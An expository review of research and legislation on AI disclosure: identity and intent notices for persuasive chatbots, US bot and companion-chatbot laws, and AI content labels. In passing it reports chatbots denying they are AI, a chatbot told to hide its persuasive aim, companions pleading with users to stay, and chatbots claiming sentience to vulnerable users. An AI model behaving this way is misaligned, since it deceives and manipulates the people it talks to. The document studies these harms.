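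In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 participants play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a program. In each round, the two players separately choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn more in a single round by not cooperating. The researchers correctly told about half of the participants whether their partner was a person or a program, and told the rest the opposite.

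Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, because the bots were better at keeping cooperation going. But believing that their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. The effect of this belief was not significant in the first round, but it was in the second and third, and the gap lasted for the rest of the game, however well the bot behaved. Telling another 190 people that they would do better to treat the bot like a human made no difference.

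In 2019, machines that could hold a phone conversation were still new, and Google's Duplex, which booked restaurant tables by phone and said "um" like a person, had recently caused a public argument about deception. Few people had talked to a capable machine, so learning that a caller was a bot gave them a reason to expect a bad conversation. These experiments are weak evidence of how disclosure affects someone who opens ChatGPT in 2026, but they show why a company might want to hide its bots and why legislators thought it worth stopping them.

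### One chatbot, three kinds of notice

The most informative test of a modern notice took place in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) gave each of 1,500 UK adults one of 60 policy proposals and measured their support for it, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after they exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the proposal. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with instructions to persuade people using facts and evidence and not to reveal this aim. The conversation was presented as outreach from a campaign for the policy.

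One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge, which said that the conversation partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. Participants in this group had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and banners above and below the chat repeated the message. The third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added, which is a notice of what a system is trying to get the user to believe or do, and how. It named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the chatbot's instructions and warned that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt.

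| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position | Recalled the notice | Said they had talked to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | – | 98% |
| AI-identity notice | 13.1 points | 97.8% | 99% |
| AI-identity notice and intent disclosure | 6.3 points | 79.1% (intent disclosure) | 99% |

The half-point gap between the first two rows almost disappears when the analysis adjusts for people's starting attitudes. The adjusted effect of the identity notice on persuasion is 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. Before collecting data, the researchers set equivalence bounds of ±3.7 points, or 0.15 of their pilot's standard deviation of 24.5. The whole interval lies within those bounds, which is positive evidence that any effect is small.

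A bound of 3.7 points is fairly generous, because a notice that reduced the shift by that much would have removed nearly 30% of the chatbot's influence, which many regulators would consider a success. The interval supports a tighter limit than the test required. In these data, the identity notice is unlikely to have removed more than about 2 of the 12.6 points, or a sixth.

Nearly everyone shown the notice remembered it, but they already knew what it said. In the group without a notice, 98% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% remembered a label they had never been shown. The chatbot's long, polished and fact-filled replies probably made it obvious that it was an AI. The notice therefore completed the first three steps between display and action but failed at the fourth, because it told almost nobody anything new. A larger or more frequent notice would not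 have helped.

### Why the purpose matters more than the machine

The intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the identity notice alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 issues.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain this with persuasion knowledge, a theory that the marketing researchers Friestad and Wright published in 1994. People learn over the years how advertisers, salespeople and campaigners try to influence them. Once they recognise an attempt to persuade them, they use that knowledge to question what the speaker wants, notice the tactics and look for flaws in the argument. They have no reason to do so in a conversation that seems merely informative, even if they know the speaker is a machine, because machines routinely give people neutral information. On this theory, a disclosure works when it reveals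 an aim that people had not recognised, and adds little when the aim is already plain, as in a television advertisement.

Participants' other answers fit the theory. On seven-point scales, those who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.7 points higher on awareness of being persuaded and 0.5 points higher on arguing back in their heads than those who saw only the identity notice. In the chats, 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, about twice the share in the other groups. They did not become significantly angrier. Participants answered these questions after reporting their attitudes, so the answers can't prove that recognising the persuasion attempt caused the resistance.

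About a fifth of the third group could not recall the intent disclosure. If it worked only on people who could, its effect on them was larger than the average suggests. Dividing the simple difference in attitude change by the difference in recall (1.4% of the identity-notice group also "remembered" an intent disclosure) gives

6.66 ÷ (0.791 − 0.014) ≈ 8.6 points.

#### What it costs the campaign

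Participants who saw the intent disclosure rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, each by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The identity notice alone caused no such backlash. Campaigns therefore have good reason to resist intent disclosures but little reason to resist identity notices. The backlash would also affect a health authority that disclosed it was using a chatbot to promote vaccination.

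Less persuasion isn't always better for the user. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each of them held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Its instructions were to argue truthfully for the view most economists share. Some participants first read a warning that sources favouring the opposing party dominated the model's training data. The strongest warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

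Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Among people who had held the misconception firmly, 34% gave it up completely without a warning, compared with 22% with the strongest warning. Like the participants who saw the intent disclosure, those who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but they were resisting a correction that most economists would endorse.

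A warning about a speaker's motives can thus make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's measures don't show whether participants became better at telling the chatbot's sound claims from its unsound ones. Participants did have some reason for suspicion, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the same style of prompt lowered the share of accurate claims from OpenAI's GPT-4o to 62%, compared with 78% under other prompts.

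#### How far the result might carry

Each participant saw the intent disclosure once. A person who saw it in every sales chat might stop reading it, as the students in the three-week phone experiment gradually stopped heeding warnings about risky apps. The disclosure also combined several pieces of information, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Most of the effect may have come from the sentence saying that the chatbot's job was to change their opinion, or from learning that the chatbot had orders to conceal this. Such orders would make almost anyone suspicious, and an honest campaign would have none to disclose.

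The researchers also chose issues on which chatbots had already persuaded people, and used one model with one highly effective prompt. Both notices therefore had a large persuasive effect to reduce, and would probably reduce it by fewer points elsewhere.

The hardest problem in practice is ensuring that the disclosure is true. The card could quote the chatbot's instructions because the researchers had written them. A company would be describing its own aims, and it could use bland words or train the model to pursue a sales goal that doesn't appear in the prompt. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they targeted the audience, but do not cover chatbots. An intent disclosure also suits a campaign or sales bot much better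 than a general assistant, which may have no single aim to disclose.

### When people believe the AI is human

Nearly everyone in the British experiment knew they were talking to an AI. Two other experiments misled some participants about this, so they better show how a notice might affect people who would otherwise assume they were talking to a person.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for the conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference. A further statistical comparison strongly favoured the hypothesis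 that neither the label nor a more human tone mattered.

An "expert" could be an AI, but 45% of the "expert" group clearly referred to their partner as a person in written comments. Another 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence persuade people, regardless of who seems to supply them.

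Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found otherwise when the subject was Covid-19. Their chatbot lowered confidence in a conspiracy theory by 7 points when participants knew it was an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a student, journalist or trainee social worker. To make the deception convincing, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI also considered it less neutral.

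The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those who remained, about 180 in that group, may have been the most gullible and so the easiest to persuade. By a rough calculation, if none of the 87 had changed their minds at all, including them would have brought the group's average to just under 9 points. That is still above 7, but the difference could easily be chance. The label's true effect is probably smaller than the published one.

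Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is at stake, and that they have become warier of AI since the earlier experiment. Either could be right. So an identity notice may reduce persuasion somewhat when it corrects a false belief about the speaker. Less persuasion would have been a loss here, because the chatbot was arguing against conspiracy theories.

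### Where identity is still news

In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly varied an automated dispatcher's phone calls to 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the dispatcher disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot. Adding filler words and interjections made them over 5.6% more likely to respond, and outcomes improved even when the chatbot also identified itself. A company can therefore make the required disclosure and partly offset its effect by making the voice sound more human.

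The 11% is far below Luo and colleagues' 79.7%, but the drivers were hearing about paid work, while the customers in Luo's study were hearing a sales pitch, so the gap doesn't measure how attitudes have changed since 2019. The paper's reference number dates from 2022, so the calls probably came before today's voice models. Field evidence from 2025 and 2026 is scarce, and a trial with current voices would be more useful than another experiment with a text chatbot.

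These phone experiments measured whether people hung up, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's design left out because participants had to exchange two rounds of messages before moving on. An identity notice could matter even if it leaves the arguments just as persuasive, because fewer people may stay to hear them.

In customer service, the notice can help people decide whether to ask for a human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that this could leave people worse off if they wait for a person when the bot would have solved the problem sooner. The notice could also make some conversations easier, since people may complain more freely when they aren't worried about hurting someone's feelings.

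Social media users often have only a short post from which to judge whether its author is a bot. *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), an analysis of a proposed law by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a study of 1,000 people in which most could not tell human posts from a bot's. Fraudsters and propagandists gain most from this confusion and are the least likely to add a notice. The committee accepts this but argues that notices from honest companies would teach people how common bots are and make them more vigilant. Notices could also make people less vigilant, because those who expect bots to identify themselves might assume that an account without a notice belongs to a person.

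#### Bots that deny being bots

A notice at the top of the screen is much less useful if the chatbot contradicts it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) quotes a WIRED test of Meta's celebrity-based characters. The app displayed "Messages are generated by AI", but when a reporter asked a character called Max whether it was an AI, it said there was "No AI here".

How a company sets up a chatbot affects whether it says it is an AI when asked. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that long persona descriptions made models less likely to disclose this, even if the descriptions gave no instructions about disclosure. The effect of adding the sentence "Always disclose you are AI when asked" varied by company and between text and speech. Another test, *RealityTest* (2026), places models in the role of a bank's representative handling a disputed payment, by chat or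 by phone. Some versions add an instruction to stay in character or never to admit to being an AI. Customers who ask whether they are talking to an AI want to know the answer, so a truthful reply probably informs a larger share of the people who see or hear it than a banner does.

### California's bot law

California has the longest experience with a general identity rule. Its law, Senate Bill 1001, took effect in July 2019. Sampson and Van Eecke write in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that lawyers generally read it as covering customer-service bots. But its wording is narrow. A person breaks the law only by using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication and to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone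 who clearly discloses the bot avoids all liability.

The law doesn't cover a bot that poses as a friend and sells nothing, and it arguably doesn't cover a sales bot that passes for human but describes its product accurately. Prosecutors would also have to prove the operator's intent, which is much harder than proving that a notice was missing.

The law gave few people the means to enforce it. An early draft would have required platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly and send regular reports to the state's attorney general, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018). The final version instead placed no duty on platforms' service providers. Individuals probably could not sue to enforce the law, according to an analysis from ABTL (2019), a lawyers' association. The legislature expected the law to cost the state tens of thousands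 of dollars, too little to pay for much litigation.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's review of the law, six years after it took effect, cited no case of enforcement. The bill under review, Assembly Bill 410, would have dropped the law's test of intent. It would have required any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human to identify itself in its first message and answer truthfully when asked, and it would have let public prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation. The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 and Microsoft supported it, but a committee held it back on 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025).

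State attorneys general have been applying older consumer-protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws to AI products, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the accusations described in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) concern deceptive safety claims and risks to the public, not bots posing as people. California's newer law on companion chatbots lets individuals sue, according to the National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026).

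Despite the lack of cases, the 2019 law may have led some companies to add notices on their lawyers' advice. But many would have done so anyway, since disclosure is the industry standard for customer-service bots, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. There is no before-and-after count of notices to show how many the law prompted.

### The right to know

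In a statement quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Lori Wilson, who wrote Assembly Bill 410, based the case for it on people's right to know whether they are talking to a human or a machine online, not on changed behaviour. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt made a similar argument in Nature Middle East (2019), in response to the cooperation experiment. Mittelstadt wanted people to have this right in most situations, or at least wherever the conversation could cause material or psychological harm, and warned that the benefits of dealing with another person are hard to quantify and easy to lose in the pursuit of efficiency.

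Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues took the argument against disclosure seriously. Their players earned more when they cooperated more, so people might sensibly prefer not to know that their partner was a bot. Orchestras similarly hold auditions behind a screen so that prejudice won't stop them from hiring the best musicians. But the researchers held that respect for people's autonomy and dignity meant leaving the choice to those affected. A bot can't ask permission to pass as human, because the question would reveal that it is a bot. People would instead have to agree in advance to a general policy of letting machines deceive them in certain situations.

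That seems a lot to ask in exchange for smoother customer service. Lost sales are also a weak objection to disclosure, because a company isn't entitled to sales that depend on customers mistaking a machine for a person.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that requiring every chatbot, not just deceptive ones, to disclose that it is an AI serves no significant public interest and violates the constitutional right to free speech. The Assembly committee found both points debatable, since courts routinely uphold disclosure rules and the bill would not restrict what else a bot could say. The committee also narrowed the bill to bots that people could reasonably mistake for humans, which answers part of the objection.

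If people have a right to know, a notice that changes no attitudes can still be worth requiring for the few who had not realised. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, about 2% of the group without a notice said they had talked to a human or weren't sure. Among a million users, that would be 20,000 people. The argument applies much more strongly to lifelike phone calls and to bots that lie when asked whether they are AI. A right to know would also cover the AI's purpose, since someone who knows that a caller is an AI but not that its job is to change their vote is still missing the more important fact.

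## Repeated reminders in companion chatbots

Most chatbot users already know they are talking to an AI when they see an identity notice at the start of a conversation, yet several US states now require some companies to repeat the notice every few hours in companion chatbots. According to Levi, McTigue and Slawe in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law*, California's law defines these chatbots as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over many conversations.

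Replika and Character.AI are well-known companion chatbots, but many people confide in general assistants instead. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites UK research on people who use AI for emotional support. Only 5% of them used a chatbot marketed for companionship.

### What the laws require

New York requires companion chatbot operators to remind users of all ages every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. Operators must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to Higley (2026) in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*.

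Under California's Senate Bill 243, operators must tell adults that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person could otherwise take it for a human, and they don't have to repeat the notice. If they know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, and at least every three hours they must remind the minor that it isn't human and suggest a break. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so Levi and colleagues suggest showing adults the notice even if most will realise they are talking to an AI.

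According to JCOTS, legislators in 34 states introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists 11 states with such laws as of June. The table gives those states' reminder intervals, taken from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*.

| Required reminders | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
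| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Two Virginia bills would have gone further by requiring a pop-up every 30 minutes, but the legislature sent them to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study.

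A three-hour reminder may not reach people who use a companion chatbot in short visits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes interviews with 14 Replika users, who talked to the app every day for anything from minutes to hours, often in spare moments. Someone who opens an app 20 times a day for 10 minutes each time uses it for 3 hours and 20 minutes, but would never see the reminder if the operator counted each visit separately.

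### The harm legislators have in mind

Legislators acted after several teenagers and young adults who had used chatbots died by suicide. The reminders are mainly a response to emotional dependence, in which people rely on a chatbot so heavily that they withdraw from others or can't cope when it changes. Supporters assume that users will become less attached if they remember that the chatbot isn't human and can't feel anything for them.

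Researchers don't yet know how common such harm is. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. Some smaller studies that JCOTS cites found the opposite, at least over days or weeks. Even if the average harm is small, a few users suffer severely, so a reminder could still be worthwhile if it works for them.

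### The argument that reminders could backfire

In a February 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argue that mandatory reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they don't oppose every reminder but want research into wording and timing.

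#### Users already know

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo start from the best-supported part of their argument, that people who become attached to a chatbot already know it isn't human. They had earlier studied how Replika users described their experiences. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) cites this work as a grounded-theory analysis, in which researchers build their categories from people's accounts instead of testing a hypothesis. Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that users formed long friendships and romances with the chatbot while fully aware of what it was.

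*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes the same pattern in a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. Users formed deep attachments to the chatbots while denying that they had "real" human qualities. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports that the research institute Data & Society talked to users, clinicians and developers about emotional support from chatbots for over a year, and found that its participants were not confused about this either.

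Studies like these probably miss the most confused users, who are less likely to volunteer for an interview. In March 2025 a 76-year-old retired chef with cognitive problems left his home in New Jersey to meet a young woman in New York who was really a Meta chatbot.

Knowing that a chatbot isn't human also differs from believing that it has no feelings. Laestadius accepts that people can know it isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". New York's sentence about emotion addresses the belief about feelings, so some users could learn something from it that they wouldn't learn from a plain identity notice.

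#### Knowing may encourage confiding

Campos-Castillo argues that people confide in chatbots because they aren't human and so won't judge, tease or gossip. Users interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) gave similar reasons. They described AI companions as free of the social risks of confiding in people, and one felt safer telling an AI things because other people would judge them for oversharing. These users were explaining a general preference, not reacting to a reminder, so it is an inference that reminders would make people confide more.

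*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies in which 492 people had text conversations designed to build a relationship quickly. They received replies written in advance by either humans or a language model. In the emotional conversations, the AI's replies created more closeness than the humans' did, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human.

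People's beliefs about their partner therefore affected how close they felt. However, participants were getting to know a new partner. Someone who has spent a year with a companion they know is an AI may react quite differently to being reminded of it.

#### Confiding may deepen attachment

Decades of research on relationships between people support the idea that sharing intimate details strengthens attachment. The evidence on chatbots is thinner. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), participants expressed dependence after they had confided in a chatbot and received support, but this doesn't establish that confiding caused the dependence. People with more problems may both confide more and need more support.

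*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users over time. More intensive use at the start predicted continued chatbot use at the follow-up (odds ratio 1.95), but greater self-disclosure did not (odds ratio 0.85, not statistically significant). Continued use is only a rough indicator of attachment, but the result does not support a simple progression from confiding in a chatbot to depending on it.

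#### Being reminded may hurt

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that reminders will distress isolated people. They point to a "bittersweet paradox" in which users take comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it is artificial. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". In the Replika study, some people described feeling suicidal after a software fault made their companion behave erratically and broke the illusion. Nobody has shown that a reminder has the same effect.

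Their most serious concern is that a reminder could encourage someone to attempt suicide to join the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message. This message is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a reminder has ever had this effect.

If users already know that a companion is an AI, a reminder can affect them only by bringing the fact to mind at a particular moment. That might make them confide more, feel lonelier, or close the app and phone a friend. The two researchers have good evidence against the assumption that users mistake companions for people, but the harm they predict from reminders is still a hypothesis.

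### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to have measured whether reminders in companion chatbots reduce dependence, other harm or even time spent chatting. The closest is probably *Safety Nudges* (2026), in which participants saw warnings about AI risks during their conversations with ChatGPT or Claude for about a week. The study did not establish whether their behaviour changed afterwards, and differences between weeks could have come from changes in what they used the chatbot for.

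Companies are better placed than outside researchers to find out whether reminders work. Laestadius points out that outside researchers would struggle to get ethical approval for experiments on people in crisis, and that the companies hold the relevant data. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. In one, OpenAI asks users whether "this is a good time for a break", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear, but it does not seem to have published any figures on whether people stop chatting.

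From January 2027, Washington will require reminders every three hours for adults, while neighbouring Oregon will require them only for minors. If operators followed each state's minimum, researchers could compare how adults' long sessions changed in the two states. The comparison would fail if companies showed the reminders everywhere. This is quite possible, since FPF's *The Rest of the West* warns that differences between state laws could push operators towards the strictest standard.

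#### Lessons from phone apps

Research on phone overuse gives some indication of what to expect from repeated reminders. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a systematic review in which strict lockouts worked better than notifications, but the lockouts often frustrated users. It also describes a six-week field experiment with 280 people, in which adding a short wait before an app opened and an option to cancel reduced openings by 57%.

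That is a large effect, but the tool made people wait before they started, whereas a chatbot reminder arrives after hours of conversation and users may be able to dismiss it with a tap. A reminder that always looks the same will probably also become less effective as users get used to it, which happened with the unchanging warnings in the three-week experiment with students' phones.

The companion can also undermine a break reminder. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions often expressed needs, which made users feel responsible for looking after them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) found that, in accounts relevant to teenagers, some users felt guilty about leaving the chatbot. A break reminder is unlikely to have much effect if the chatbot's next message is a plea to stay.

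### The case for reminders

JCOTS acknowledges that the evidence is thin but recommends break reminders every two hours for all users and a permanent on-screen statement that the chatbot isn't human. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association also favours regular notifications. People may be harmed during the wait for better evidence, and a line of text is easy to add and remove.

The case for reminders is stronger for children, who are still developing impulse control and critical thinking. A survey cited by JCOTS found that 13- and 14-year-olds are more likely than older teenagers to trust what chatbots tell them. People with delusions may also need something to contradict the chatbot. JCOTS describes a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm, in which the chatbots had claimed to be sentient and returned the users' affection.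 A reminder would at least dispute those claims, though someone with delusions might well believe the chatbot instead.

Long sessions are a sensible place to intervene. Some of the research JCOTS cites suggests that they make delusional spirals more likely and can cause a chatbot's safeguards to fail. A reminder might therefore affect few conversations but a larger share of the dangerous ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of sessions last more than three hours, half of all serious harm occurs after that point, and a reminder ends one in ten of these sessions. Only 0.2% of all sessions would end early, but if the harm fell in proportion, the reminder would prevent

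0.50 × 0.10 = 5%

of it. The result depends equally on both of these invented figures, and no published experiment appears to have measured how often a reminder ends a session.

California's reminder tells users that the chatbot isn't human and suggests that they take a break. The objections apply mainly to the first message, which could hurt a lonely person. A legislature could require only the break message and still prohibit chatbots from lying about what they are, a prohibition Laestadius supports.

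The timing of reminders is harder to resolve. Oduro wants disclosures to appear during emotionally heavy exchanges and to explain the system's limitations and the signs of dependence. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, suggest limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about reminders in those conversations and want to know when operators should pause them. A trial could randomise the timing, but it would need close clinical supervision.

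### Alternatives to reminders

Some legislators have instead restricted how companion chatbots behave. Washington and Oregon prohibit manipulative engagement techniques more strictly than California does, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). Oregon also requires operators to prevent their chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. JCOTS recommends that the default version flatter users less and that leaving be as easy as staying. These limits don't require anyone to read a notice, but they would have to reduce dependence without removing the comfort some people get from a companion.

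Researchers can test limits on human-like behaviour fairly directly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chatted for 15 minutes and then received either an ordinary reply to their goodbye or one meant to keep them chatting, for example by expressing neediness. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to vary its relationship-seeking behaviour in small steps, and measured the effects on people. Such evidence could help a regulator decide how much human-like behaviour to allow, as well as whether to allow it.

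Crisis protocols, which refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to a helpline, address a narrower but more urgent problem than reminders do. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a test in which experimenters sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps. More than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky. JCOTS cites another test that simulated teenagers' health emergencies, in which companion chatbots responded appropriately 22% of the time, compared with more than 80% for general assistants.

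From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. A high number could result from good crisis detection, many false alarms or many users in distress. To judge a protocol, regulators would also need to know how many crises it missed and how often people contacted the service they were referred to.

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, proposes the strictest option, which is to keep children off companion chatbots. Its supporters would have to show that age checks work and that teenagers wouldn't have the same conversations elsewhere. Teenagers in a UK survey cited by JCOTS preferred ChatGPT as a "companion".

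## AI labels on content: what viewers conclude from them

Unlike most AI-identity notices, AI labels often give people new information, because many can't tell whether a picture or an article came from an AI. In experiments, most people believe the labels. Their conclusions are harder to predict, because viewers mainly want to know whether a post is true, and the label gives only its origin.

### Persuasion

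In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a written argument for one of four policies on which few people have firm opinions, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, according to a 2025 preprint by Gallegos and colleagues, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. Some participants read that an "expert AI model" had written the argument, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

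The arguments moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that shift by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the text was or whether they intended to share it.

The AI label didn't affect how convincing readers found the argument. Disbelief can't explain this, because 94.6% of the people who saw the label accepted it. The label was also new information for many readers. Among people who saw no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the text, while 39% thought a human had.

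The confidence interval suggests that the AI label removed at most about 1.7 of the 9.74 points, or 18%. The comparison with the human label is less clear, because the text moved people 1.04 points less when they thought an AI rather than an expert had written it, but the data are compatible with a gap of nearly 3 points. Older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. Under most labelling laws, however, human writing would carry no label, so the comparison with unlabelled text is the better guide to policy.

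Two features of the experiment may have kept the label from making the arguments less persuasive. "Expert AI model" is more flattering than "AI-generated," the label most platforms would use. The arguments also relied on evidence, which readers can judge regardless of who supplies it. Gallegos and colleagues think a label could weaken a message more if the message imitates a personal, human appeal.

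#### Fake confessions

A video of someone confessing to a crime is different, because it is worthless as evidence if the person never said the words. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments (with 175, 275 and 223 people) to test whether people disregard such a video once they know it is fake. In the first two, participants watched a fictional official, John Carter, apparently admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

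In the second experiment, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning concluded from it that Carter was guilty. A general warning that deepfakes exist lowered this to 62.5%, and a specific warning that this video was a deepfake lowered it to 47.1%. In a control group, where slot machine noise covered the incriminating words, the figure was 10.4%.

On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), the average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 in the control group. The share of the video's effect that the warning removed was therefore

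(2.14 − 0.62) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 63%.

That is a large reduction, though each group had only 34 to 48 people. Some participants didn't believe the warning, but this explains only part of the video's remaining influence. Across the three experiments, 45% to 54% of the people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty.

The fictional setting may partly explain this seemingly irrational result. Carter doesn't exist, and participants knew almost nothing else about him. Someone could reasonably assume that a story about a bribery confession is about a corrupt official, whether or not the video is real. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of explanation.

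Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a fuller story with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read statements about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a local politician. The warning said that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false", which is much stronger than an AI label. The warning reduced the video's influence, but people who saw the warning still thought the politician guiltier than those who had seen no video. The case was again fictional, so the same doubt applies, but the larger sample makes it unlikely that the earlier result was due to chance.

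Warnings also affected how viewers judged genuine videos. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely described a real recording of Carter's confession as a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. The general warning made people less sure of his guilt without making them more likely to think the recording was fake. A politician caught on camera could exploit this by calling the footage a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason.

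### Perceived accuracy

People often trust a text less when they learn that an AI wrote it, even if they find its argument just as persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample for measuring this, because its 3,861 British adults were drawn at random from postal addresses rather than from volunteers on a survey website. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, styled like the BBC's website. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report.

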